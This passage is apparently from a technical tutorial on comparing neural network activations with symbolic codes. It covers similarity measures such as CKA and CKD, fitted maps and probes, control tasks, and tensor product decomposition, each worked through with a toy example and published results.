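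Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,024 images and their captions and 204 pairs of vision and language models. As in the original study, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA scores and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The researchers conclude that the trend in overall geometry largely disappears, although some correlation remains.

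Another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the ten closest inputs to each input in each space and counts how many appear in both lists. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. Its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours and *n* the number of inputs, so here it is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however long the vectors are. The models matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in the exact distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

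The formula for the chance level of neighbour overlap holds only when no two distances are equal, but symbolic codes produce many ties. In the toy code, AA is equally far from AC and CA, so its single nearest neighbour is undefined. The analyst has to break such ties at random and estimate the chance level by shuffling.

### Centered Kernel Distance

Some of the remaining bias in CKA comes from dividing by the two norms. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a measure without the division:

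CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩

Here K and L are the centred matrices of inner products, each divided by its number of units, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the average product of their matching entries. CKA is the cosine between the two matrices, and CKD is the distance between them. Each of the three terms in CKD² has an unbiased estimator, so CKD² does too.

They also bound the error. With *M* inputs and *N*₁ and *N*₂ randomly sampled units, let ε = 1/*M* + 1/*N*₁ + 1/*N*₂. The variance of the estimate is then at most a constant times

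CKD² × ε + ε²

This rate does not depend on the dimension of the input space, so varied inputs such as natural images need not require vastly more samples than simple ones. With one million measurements from each system, ε is 0.003 for 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, but 0.02 for 100 units and 10,000 inputs. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise keeping the numbers of inputs and units roughly equal. This advice applies mainly to brain recordings, since an analyst who records all of a network's units has no sampling error from the units and only needs more inputs.

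One objection to finding a zero point by shuffling, as Gröger and colleagues do, is that it leaves the biases from limited sampling in place. The objection is fair if the analyst wants to know how similar two spaces are, but it matters less if the analyst only wants to know whether they are related at all.

CKD depends on scale, which is a serious drawback for symbolic models. The paper that introduced CKD acknowledges this in general terms. Applied directly to the toy data, the formula gives 4.5. Doubling every activation raises it to 100.5, while CKA stays at 0.80. The numbers in a symbolic code have no natural scale, so the analyst would have to rescale one of the spaces first, and dividing by an estimated size brings back the kind of ratio that CKD was meant to avoid.

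### Noise and sample size during training

The amount of training data also affects similarity by changing the networks themselves. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same task, then measured how well neighbours in one network predicted neighbours in the other.

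For a simple linear network with *d* inputs and *n* training examples, they derive the correlation between what the two networks learn. If the signal and the noise have equal variance and α = *n*/*d*, the correlation is

- α / (1 + 1/(1 − α)) when α is below 1
- 1 / (1 + 1/(α − 1)) when α is above 1

With *d* = 200, the correlation is 0.17 for 100 training examples, 0.08 for 180, 0.5 for 400 and 0.8 for 1,000. Similarity is lowest near 200 examples, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly. There it fits the noise closely, and the two networks were trained with different noise. Reducing the noise always increased the similarity. The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks and in classification tasks with real data.

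Umar and Laio also found that the networks that performed better on new data were not always more similar to each other. An analyst who finds that a symbolic model matches one network better than another should therefore check whether the networks had comparable training data. Umar and Laio did not test symbolic models, but noise that makes two networks differ could plausibly also make them differ from a symbolic code.

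### Reporting a score

An analyst can report a similarity score as follows:

1. Before looking at any scores, choose the measure and normalisation, and list every layer, token and role scheme to be tried.
2. Compute debiased CKA or RSA, and state the number of inputs and the participation ratio of each space.
3. Shuffle the inputs at least 999 times, within groups if the inputs are grouped. Repeat the whole search in each shuffle and record the best score.
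4. Run the same analysis on an untrained network and on trivial models such as sentence length.
5. Recompute the score on many random halves of the inputs. If the halves score higher on average than the full set, small-sample bias is probably still inflating the result. The spread among the halves also gives a rough standard error for the full score.

A complete report might read: "Debiased CKA was 0.31 (standard error 0.02) on 2,000 sentences, for the best of 48 layers and five role schemes. The best score exceeded 0.04 in 5% of 999 shuffles and never reached 0.31 (*p* = 0.001). The same search on an untrained network gave 0.12, and sentence length alone gave 0.09."

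## Fitting a map from activations to the symbolic code

The analyst can fit a function that maps each activation vector to the symbolic code for the same input, rather than comparing distances. Such a map can undo the stretch that lowered the similarity scores on the toy data, where RSA gave 0.44 and CKA 0.80 even though the activation vectors are an exact linear image of the symbolic code. The usual score is the share of the code's variance that the mapped vectors explain, which is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the code's total squared deviation from its mean. This score depends on which functions the analyst allows.

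### Rotation and scaling

Orthogonal Procrustes permits only rotations, reflections and usually one overall scaling factor. As before, let X hold the centred symbolic codes and Y the centred activation vectors. The method looks for an orthogonal matrix Q and a number *c* that minimise ‖*c*YQ − X‖², and the answer comes from a singular value decomposition:

1. Compute YᵀX and decompose it as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal. The entries of S are the singular values.
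2. Set Q = UVᵀ.
3. Set *c* to the sum of the singular values divided by ‖Y‖².

This works because only one term of the squared error depends on Q, and that term is smallest when Q cancels both U and V. The share of variance explained is then the square of the sum of the singular values, divided by ‖X‖²‖Y‖².

In the toy data, YᵀX has rows (8, 4) and (0, 4), and its singular values are about 9.15 and 3.50. Since ‖X‖² is 8 and ‖Y‖² is 24, the best map explains 12.65² / (8 × 24) ≈ 83% of the variance. It turns the activation vectors by about 18 degrees and multiplies them by 0.53. Adding back the mean of the codes gives:

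| List | Symbolic code | Mapped activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (1, 1) | (0.67, 1) |
| AC | (1, 3) | (1.33, 2.33) |
| CA | (3, 1) | (2.67, 1.67) |
| CC | (3, 3) | (3.33, 3) |

Each mapped vector is still closest to the right code, so a decoder that picked the nearest code would get all four lists right. The unexplained 17% comes from the stretch, which no rotation can remove. Without the scaling factor, the same rotation explains only 16%, because the activation vectors are too long.

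### Canonical correlation and affine regression

Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sum of the activation coordinates and the weighted sum of the code coordinates that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. To compute them, the analyst "whitens" each space by applying a linear map that makes its coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. The canonical correlations are the singular values of the whitened YᵀX, divided by the number of inputs. Whitening removes any stretch, so both canonical correlations in the toy data are exactly 1.

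A single high canonical correlation can be misleading, because the method may mix the coordinates of the symbolic code. If a network stored only the sum of the two letters' numbers, AC and CA would have the same activation vector. The first canonical correlation would still be 1, because the sum of the code's two coordinates can be recovered exactly from the activations. The analyst should report every canonical correlation and check which mixtures of fillers and roles each one involves.

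Affine regression leaves the symbolic code as it is, and predicts each coordinate from a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. If h₁ and h₂ are the two activations, least squares gives

first letter = (h₁ − h₂)/2 − 1

second letter = h₂ + 1

These formulas undo W and b exactly, so they explain 100% of the variance.

Regression can also ignore everything in the activations that the code leaves out. Suppose the toy network is given every list in both upper and lower case and also has the unit that is 100 for capitals. The letters now account for about 0.2% of the variance in the activations. Regression still recovers them perfectly by giving the third unit a weight of zero, while the share that Procrustes explains falls from 83% to 0.2%. An analyst who reports a perfect regression should also report how much of the activations' variance the symbolic code explains. Mapping from the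 code to the activations, which the next section describes, measures this directly.

### Nonlinear maps

A neural network with a hidden layer can go further and calculate things that the target model never calculated. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the toy network represents that a list's two letters match. The target is 1 for AA and CC and 0 for AC and CA. The best affine map predicts 0.5 for all four lists and explains nothing. But a small network can recover both letters as above and then compute

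match = 1 − |first letter − second letter| / 2

The probe needs only two hidden units, because |z| = max(z, 0) + max(−z, 0). Its predictions are perfect, but the activations supplied only the letters, and the probe compared them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that has lost no information. A linear map is easier to interpret because the network's next layer could extract the same information in one step. Some researchers still prefer nonlinear probes because a network may encode a useful property nonlinearly, and a linear probe would miss it.

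### What freedom costs

Even an affine map can fit noise. If an analyst uses *p* random predictors to explain an unrelated target on *n* inputs, least squares explains on average a share

*p* / (*n* − 1)

of the variance. The centred target is a vector in *n* − 1 dimensions, and the predictors span *p* of them. A target that points in a random direction has on average that share of its squared length in the span. With 100 activation units and 201 inputs, the regression "explains" 50% of pure noise. On new inputs, its squared error is about twice the variance of the target, so its explained variance is about −100%, and predicting the average every time would be better.

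With 4,096 activation dimensions and only 2,000 sentences, a map can fit any symbolic code perfectly, including one for the wrong role scheme. Canonical correlation analysis has even more freedom to fit. Centred data from 200 inputs vary in at most 199 dimensions. If the activations vary in 64 dimensions and a left-to-right code for six-letter lists varies in 150, these total 214, which is 15 more than 199, so at least 15 canonical correlations must equal 1 even if the activations are noise.

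The analyst therefore has to score the map on inputs that were not used to fit it. In the toy data, three lists determine an affine map, whatever the targets are. A map fitted to AA, AC and CA correctly gives (3, 3) for CC, and this prediction is the only evidence that the four lists provide. Random codes would pass this test only by luck.

Penalizing large weights also helps. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error, which shrinks the weight on each principal component by a factor of *v*/(*v* + λ), where *v* is the sum of the squared activations along that component. The analyst chooses λ using a separate part of the data. With 1,000 inputs and λ = 10, a component with a standard deviation of 1 keeps 99% of its weight, but one with a standard deviation of 0.01 keeps only 1%. This brings back some of the dependence on scale that the map was supposed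 to remove, and the penalty may suppress a faint symbolic code so much that it looks absent.

### Alignment without known pairs

All of these methods need to know which activation vector belongs with which symbolic code. The analyst usually does know, because each pair comes from the same input. When the pairing is unknown, Gromov-Wasserstein alignment looks for one using only the distances within each space. If D and D′ are the two distance matrices, it chooses a matching T that minimises the sum over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l* of

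(Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Tᵢₖ Tⱼₗ

where Tᵢₖ is how much of item *i* in one space the method assigns to item *k* in the other. The result is a good matching if items that are close together in one space have partners that are close together in the other.

Symbolic codes are hard to match by distances alone because they are so symmetrical. The four toy codes form a square, and there are eight ways to relabel its corners without changing any distance. These come from swapping A and C in the first position, swapping them in the second, swapping the two positions, or combining these swaps. So of the 24 possible matchings between the codes and the activation vectors, the correct one ties for best with seven wrong ones. With three letters that have unrelated vectors of equal length, the nine two-letter lists have 72 such relabellings. Distances alone can be evidence that a space is organised by two positions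 with interchangeable fillers, but an analyst needs some known pairs to tell which position is first or which letter is A.

### The structural probe

A fitted map can have distances as its target instead of fixed vectors. In a parse tree, which connects the words of a sentence by grammatical links, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", *chef* is one link from *was*, but *store* is four links away, even though it is next to *was* in the sentence.

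Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a linear map under which vectors reproduce these distances. If hᵢ is the activation vector for word *i* and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the tree distance between two words, the probe learns a matrix B that minimises

Σ over sentences (1/*m*²) Σᵢⱼ | *d*(*i*, *j*) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where *m* is the number of words in the sentence. This resembles RSA, because it compares distances, but the probe may first stretch the space and discard whatever directions it likes.

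Squared distance suits trees because it can match the distances in any tree exactly, provided each link gets its own dimension. Suppose a word has three dependents. Placing the word at (0, 0, 0) and the dependents at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) gives a squared distance of 1 between the word and each dependent and 2 between any two dependents, as in the tree. Ordinary distance cannot match these values because the word would have to lie exactly halfway between every two of its dependents, which is impossible with three. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the method, reports that squared distances also worked considerably better in practice.

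To turn the predicted distances into a tree, the researchers took the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. These links have no direction, so the researchers trained a second probe to map each word's vector to one whose squared length matches the word's depth in the tree. The deeper of two linked words depends on the other.

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. They found suitable maps for both but not for their baselines, which included word vectors with no information about the surrounding sentence. Oliver's Notes, a secondary source, gives UUAS scores of 79.8% for layer 7 of the smaller BERT and 82.5% for layer 15 of the larger one. UUAS is the share of the correct links that the predicted tree contains, ignoring direction and grammatical label. Like the other BERT results, these scores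 are mainly of historical interest.

The blog post also shows four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe kept the subject and verb close together in all of them, although its trees had other mistakes, such as attaching *the* to a verb. Four examples can't establish that BERT uses this distance to choose between *is* and *are*. As the post explains, a probe tests whether a model encodes a property in a form that the probe can extract, which is a narrower question than whether the model has learned the property.

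### Control tasks

Testing a probe on held-out sentences does not fully rule out that the probe has learned the task by itself, because new sentences mostly contain words from the training set. A part-of-speech probe, for example, could memorise that *cat* is a noun. It would then need only the word's identity from the target model.

Hewitt and Liang measured this with control tasks, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. In one of their examples, *ran* has label 10 in both "The cat ran quickly." and "The dog ran after!", while *cat* has 37 and *dog* has 15. The labels have no linguistic pattern, so the probe can only memorise them. The probe's "selectivity" is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

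They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, using 45 parts of speech and drawing the random labels with the same frequencies:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorising. Cutting the layer to ten units barely reduced that accuracy. Smaller training sets and weight penalties also improved selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not do so reliably.

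The results for grammatical links were less reassuring. The probe had to predict which word each word depends on, while the control task randomly assigned each vocabulary item a link to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real links and 93.0 on the random ones. A bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix, reached 89.0 and 82.4. Even a simple probe can therefore memorise a good deal when each word has few possible labels.

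Selectivity depends on the target model as well as the probe. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. When selectivity is low, high accuracy is weak evidence that the layer encodes the linguistic information, though the information may still be present.

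An analyst of letter lists can't copy these control tasks directly. Suppose a probe reads the first letter, and the control gives each of the 26 letters a random new label. If the letters have linearly independent vectors, a linear probe learns the new labels as easily as the old ones, so selectivity is close to zero even though the network represents the first letter. The control labels have to be random with respect to the structure being tested. To test a claim about binding, the analyst could give random labels to combinations of fillers and roles.

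### Nonsense sentences

A probe may also use meaning to guess grammar. In the chef sentence, chefs are more likely than stores to run, so a probe could link *chef* to *ran* without any representation of the syntax. To test this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained two syntactic probes on normal text and tested them on grammatical sentences that make no sense, which they call Jabberwocky sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem.

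Both probes did worse on nonsense sentences for every language model tested (BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa), and one lost 15.4 UUAS points on average. The researchers conclude that cues from meaning had helped the probes on ordinary text, so the original scores do not isolate syntax. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the language models were also trained on sensible text and may represent the grammar of nonsense less well. The test shows that a score on ordinary sentences overstates how much purely grammatical structure the probe finds, but it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the probe and how much from the model.

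### The Hyperdimensional Probe

While the structural probe reads out distances, Bronzini and colleagues trained a probe that maps activations to a complete vector symbolic code, which the analyst can query by unbinding. They gave language models analogies with the last word missing, such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :". Their probe's target was the code for the complete analogy, which binds *Mexico* to *peso*.

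Their method has three stages:

1. They take the last token's vectors from the second half of the model's layers, group similar vectors into five clusters, and add up the cluster averages. This gives one vector of the model's usual length.
2. A nonlinear network with 55 to 71 million parameters converts that vector to 4,096 numbers that approximate the code.
3. They unbind the result with a concept, for instance *Mexico*, and look up the closest match, which should be *peso*.

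On test examples in the training format, the predicted codes had an average cosine of 0.88 with the correct codes across six models, and 93% of their components had the right sign. When the researchers randomly permuted the input activations, the figures were 0.50 and 75%. This baseline is high because the map output nearly constant values close to −1. Adding two random rows of +1s and −1s gives zero in about half of the components. If the sign step turns those zeros into −1, about three quarters of the target is −1, and a row of only −1s scores 0.50 and 75%.

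The main experiment used different wording, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". The probe's top answer was the missing concept in 83% of cases on average, ranging from 69% for GPT-2 to 89% for Llama 3.1. The rate was 8% with permuted activations and 10% when unbinding with unrelated concepts. The probe counted a concept as present if its cosine was above 0.1. That threshold is reasonable because the highest cosine among 2,996 random candidates in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.06.

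The language models predicted the missing word only 35% of the time. The gap between model and probe was largest for Llama 4 Scout, which got 8% right while the probe found the target in 87% of cases. Bronzini and colleagues found that this model usually predicted a space, often with the right word among its next few choices, so the format of the prompt may explain much of the gap.

But the probe could also have memorised the answers. The test sentences had new wording, but they reused the pairs from training. A probe that had seen *Mexico* with *peso* thousands of times could detect *Mexico* and the topic of currencies in the activations, then output *peso* from the memorised pair. The two baselines show that the probe needs meaningful activations and a relevant query, but they do not rule out memorisation, because a probe that had memorised the pairs would also need both. The researchers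 cite Hewitt and Liang for these baselines, but neither baseline pairs the concepts at random, as a control task would. They say they could not measure how well their precautions worked.

The evidence on whether the probe memorised its training pairs is mixed. In about 2% of cases, it linked a concept to something that goes with it in a different analogy, such as *Australia* to its capital instead of its language, which the researchers regard as a sign of memorisation. But in the two models examined by category, the probe extracted no concept from about 90% of the mathematical analogies, even though it had trained on those pairs too. A method that projects the models' later layers onto their output vocabulary, and so cannot memorise the pairs, found the target in 54% of cases. The true share of cases in which the activations contain the answer may lie between 54% and 83%, but the projection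 method can also miss information, so 54% is not a strict minimum. Testing the probe on withheld pairs would be more informative than changing the wording again.

The researchers' method of choosing a query also calls for caution because it used the right answer. They tried unbinding with each concept in the prompt and with combinations of these concepts, then chose the best query by comparing the results with the prompt's concepts and the target. The low score with permuted activations suggests that this selection alone produces few correct answers. In addition, 80% of the queries used the expected concept, such as *Mexico*.

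### TPR probes

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built the filler-role structure into the probe. They studied OthelloGPT, an eight-layer Transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from 20 million game transcripts. The model was given no description of the board, but earlier researchers had found that a linear probe can read from its activations whether each square is empty, holds a piece belonging to the player about to move, or holds an opponent's piece.

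With 64 squares and three possible states, the ordinary probe learns 192 unrelated directions. The TPR probe treats squares as roles and states as fillers. It first maps the activation vector **h**, which has 512 numbers, to a binding matrix B. It then scores each square *s* and state *c* by unbinding:

score(*s*, *c*) = rₛᵀ B f_c

The 64 role vectors, the three filler vectors and the map from **h** to B are all learned. Two numbers per filler are enough to distinguish three states, because adding the same constant to all three scores doesn't change the probe's prediction.

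| Probe | Learned parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98,304 | 99% |
| TPR, 52 numbers per role and 2 per filler | 56,582 | 99% |

A TPR probe with 64 numbers per role proves little, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. It can give every square its own coordinates and store the ordinary linear probe in a different form. The directions computed from it were almost identical to those of the linear probes. Only the smaller probe has to reuse dimensions across squares.

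To check that the smaller TPR probe was more than a generic compression, they compressed the linear probe's weights with a singular value decomposition. With the same number of parameters as the TPR probe, the compressed linear probe reached 85% accuracy, and it needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the TPR probe, because it was trained to classify squares, while the decomposition only minimises the error in the weights. The TPR probe's matrix B has 52 × 2 = 104 numbers, so a fairer comparison would use a linear probe trained to classify through a bottleneck of 104 numbers.

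In another baseline, which matters more for claims about binding, they replaced OthelloGPT's activations with a sum of 64 random vectors, one for each square-state pair on the board. A TPR probe still decoded this atomic pair code with 99% accuracy, so high accuracy cannot show that the target model binds fillers to roles systematically.

Lee and colleagues also looked for evidence in the learned role vectors. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were squares next to it on the board, a much closer match than in the baselines. The row and column gaps between two squares explained 54% of the variance in the cosines between role vectors, compared with 24% for the random pair code and 3% for a probe trained on boards with randomly coloured squares. The probe and the typical positions in the game therefore account for some of the geometry, but not all of it.

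However, the probe's predictions do not determine these cosines. Multiplying every role vector by an invertible matrix, and adjusting the map to B to compensate, can change the angles between the role vectors without changing any score. The comparison with the baselines is still informative because those probes had the same design, but the 54% does not measure a unique geometry inside OthelloGPT.

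Lee and colleagues also edited the activations to change the state of chosen squares. OthelloGPT's predicted moves then matched the edited board almost perfectly, but edits based on the ordinary linear probes worked about as well. This is evidence that the encoded board state affects the model's predictions, but not that the TPR describes that encoding better than the linear probes do. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or keeps separate representations of squares and colours. They note that the analyst must know which roles and fillers to look for.

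The analyst can also obtain a probe without training one. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) derives it from a linearly transformed TPR already fitted to the activations. The analyst subtracts b and applies the pseudo-inverse W⁺ (the ordinary inverse if W is invertible) to estimate the summed tensor products. They then unbind with a role's dual vector to estimate its filler, and score each candidate filler by the dot product of its vector with that estimate. These steps are all linear except for subtracting b, so together they form an affine probe.

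For the first position in the toy data, the first two steps give (h₁ − h₂)/2 − 1, the same formula that regression found. The dot products fail there because C is 3 and A is 1, so C always scores higher. Choosing the nearest filler instead gives the right letter for all four lists. The analyst derives this probe from the fitted TPR, so it cannot learn the decoding task itself, but it is only as good as that fit.

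## Rebuilding activations from fillers and roles

The maps in the previous section run from the activations to the symbolic code, so they can discard anything in the activations that the code leaves out. A map in the other direction must reconstruct the activations from the fillers and roles alone, and whatever it fails to reproduce counts as an error. McCoy and colleagues use this direction in their DISCOVER procedure to test whether a network's vectors are linearly transformed TPRs.

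### The procedure

For one of their list-reversing networks, whose encoder turns each list into 64 numbers, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a role scheme and use it to write every list as a set of filler-role pairs.
2. Give each letter and each role a vector of 20 random numbers. The tensor product of a letter and a role then has 400 numbers, which W converts to 64, and b adds a constant shift.
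3. Adjust the letter vectors, the role vectors, W and b step by step to minimise the squared error between the rebuilt vectors and the encoder's vectors for 50,000 training lists.
4. Compute the rebuilt vectors for 5,000 new lists and feed them to the network's own decoder, with no further training of either part.
5. Count how often the decoder prints the whole reversed list correctly. This share is the approximation accuracy.

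Step 4 replaces the encoder with one formula. With bidirectional roles, the formula has about 26,600 parameters, too few to store the 3.2 million activation values from the training lists.

On the toy data, two role schemes give these rebuilt vectors:

| List | Activation vector | Left-to-right roles | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| AC | (6, 2) | (6, 2) | (7, 1) |
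| CA | (8, 0) | (8, 0) | (7, 1) |
| CC | (10, 2) | (10, 2) | (10, 2) |

Left-to-right roles fit exactly because W and b can reproduce the stretch and the shift. The bag of words gives AC and CA the same vector, so its best fit is the point halfway between their activations.

### Why squared error is not enough

The bag of words leaves a total squared error of 4, out of a total squared deviation of 24, so it explains 83% of the variance even though it loses the order of the letters. A decoder shows this loss more clearly, because it must give the same output for AC and CA and so gets at most three of the four lists right.

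The gap would be much wider if the network also had the unit that is 100 for capitals and 0 for small letters. A rebuilt vector with the correct case and average values for everything else would explain 99.8% of the variance, but a decoder that has to print the letters would get at most one list in four right. Language models have rogue dimensions that could distort a squared-error score in the same way. Conversely, a large error does no harm if it lies along directions that don't affect the decoder's output.

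Testing behaviour also has a limitation, because it only checks the information that the decoder needs. This matters little in the list networks, where only the decoder reads the vector. But a language model's vector for a full stop may also carry the sentiment of the sentence, and a decoder trained to print the words would score just as well if the rebuilt vector lacked it. The analyst should therefore report both scores.

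### Tree reconstruction error

Jacob Andreas proposed a related measure in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (2019). The analyst supplies a tree for each input, a rule for combining two vectors into one, and a measure of distance. The method then fits a vector to each basic part so that combining these vectors according to the trees gives results as close as possible to the network's vectors. The remaining distance is the tree reconstruction error.

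The tree reconstruction error depends on the combining rule. With plain addition, the toy lists AC and CA again get the same vector, and if that vector is (7, 1), the error is 1.41 for each list. If the rule instead multiplies the left part by one matrix and the right part by another before combining them, suitable matrices reduce the error to zero. A linearly transformed TPR works in much the same way, because W(f ⊗ r) is linear in the filler f when the role r is fixed, so each role multiplies its filler by a matrix. The main difference is in the scoring, since tree reconstruction error is a distance and does not involve a decoder.

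### Tensor product decomposition networks

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* introduced the "tensor product decomposition network", the procedure that DISCOVER extends. The paper's recurrent networks encoded each list of one to six digits as 60 numbers. The table gives the approximation accuracy for networks that read and write from left to right, averaged over five training runs.

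| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Interleaving takes digits alternately from the two ends of the list, and only bidirectional roles fit it well. Roles that count positions from the left fit copying better, while those that count from the right fit reversing better. The same architecture therefore learned different codes for different tasks.

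The researchers also combined encoders and decoders of different designs and found that the decoder influenced the code more. With a left-to-right encoder and a tree-building decoder, tree roles reached 0.88 on copying. With a tree encoder and a left-to-right decoder, tree roles reached only 0.53, while bidirectional roles reached 0.87.

For some networks, no role scheme gave a good approximation. One design used a decoder that wrote the output in both directions at once. When the encoder was also bidirectional, the network copied 83% of lists correctly, but no scheme scored above 0.18. The researchers suggest that this network may never have learned a robust way to represent order. That explanation fits less well when the same decoder was paired with a left-to-right encoder, because that network copied 95% of lists correctly and the best scheme still scored only 0.40. A bidirectional role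 specifies both a digit's position and the list's length, so it can reproduce any scheme based on those two facts. These networks may therefore have used roles that depend on the other digits, or a code that is not a sum of filler-role pairs.

Further experiments on a reversing network tested the parts of the formula. With filler vectors of length 10 and role vectors of length 6, the approximation accuracy was 0.99. Removing W reduced it to 0.0002, even though 10 × 6 already matched the network's 60 units, so W does more than adjust the size. Keeping W but shortening the role vectors also hurt:

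| Filler length | Role length | Approximation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.02 |

Lists of up to six digits have six right-to-left positions, and six role vectors can be linearly independent only if each has at least six dimensions. Smolensky's condition for exact unbinding, that the role vectors be linearly independent, would suggest the drop below six dimensions.

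The researchers also replaced the tensor product with two of the binding rules that produce shorter vectors. Multiplying matching entries worked as well as the tensor product when the vectors had length 60 (0.99 with bidirectional roles), but reached only 0.39 at length 20. Circular convolution at length 60 reached 0.96 with right-to-left roles and 0.07 with bidirectional ones. The 0.07 probably reflects failed training or vectors that were too short, since bidirectional roles can always reproduce right-to-left ones if different roles can share the same vector.

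### Sentence encoders

The same paper applied the method to four sentence encoders of the time. InferSent and SPINN were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Skip-thought to predict neighbouring sentences, and the Stanford sentiment model to rate film reviews. Because none of them came with a decoder that outputs the sentence, the researchers trained classifiers on the original vectors and measured how often their predictions for the rebuilt vectors matched those for the originals.

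On three of four tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase, the bag of words did about as well as any structured scheme. The exception was the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither:

| Roles | InferSent | Skip-thought | Stanford sentiment | SPINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Right-to-left | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
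| Bidirectional | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Bag of words | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Tree roles did best for the sentiment model and SPINN, the two encoders that process a sentence as a tree. No scheme worked for Skip-thought, whose agreement of 0.37 is close to guessing among three labels.

A high score for the bag of words is hard to interpret here because many of these judgments barely depend on word order. A vector could encode order faithfully even if the classifier doesn't use it. The researchers therefore added a test that needs no classifier. Under left-to-right roles, "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", because both differences leave only *now* in third position. Under right-to-left roles, the equation should fail. They built many such equations, each valid for only some role schemes, and measured how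 far apart the two sides were. For all four encoders, the two sides were farthest apart in the equations that require only a bag of words, and closest or nearly closest in those for bidirectional roles. The researchers conclude that the encoders represented structure weakly, and that information about which words were present largely masked it.

### Learning the roles

In all of these tests, the analyst has to guess the role scheme. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, instead trained a second network to find a role scheme for a recurrent network that had learned SCAN. SCAN is an artificial task of translating commands into actions, such as "jump opposite left" into two left turns and a jump. The recurrent network got 98.5% of new commands right.

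The role learner has 50 role vectors. It takes the command as input and gives each word 50 weights, one for each role vector, that add up to 1. The word's role vector is the weighted average of the 50 vectors. The role learner learns these weights together with the filler vectors, W and b. A penalty pushes each word's weights towards a single role, because a symbolic scheme should not split a word between roles.

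| Roles | Approximation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, weighted averages | 94.8% |
| Learned, largest weight set to 1 after training | 81.7% |
| Learned, one role per word, then all vectors refitted | 92.4% |
| Wickelroles | 44.0% |
| Bidirectional | 10.7% |
| Right-to-left | 7.0% |
| Left-to-right | 6.7% |
| Bag of words | 4.5% |

An analyst who tried only the hand-made role schemes would have concluded that this network had little symbolic structure. A low score may therefore mean only that the analyst has not thought of the right roles.

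Learned roles raise the same worry as a nonlinear probe. The role learner is itself a recurrent network that can use the rest of the command, so it might do some of the computation that the analyst attributes to the target network. Soulos and colleagues report two results that limit this worry. Accuracy stayed at 92.4% when each word could carry only one of 50 labels. They also used the training commands to write explicit rules for which word gets which role, and these rules predicted the learned roles just as well on test commands. Such rules are easier to inspect than a set of weights.

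McCoy and colleagues returned to hand-made schemes in 2026 to study how networks represent structure. They chose tasks simple enough that they could guess which structure to look for.

### Letter lists

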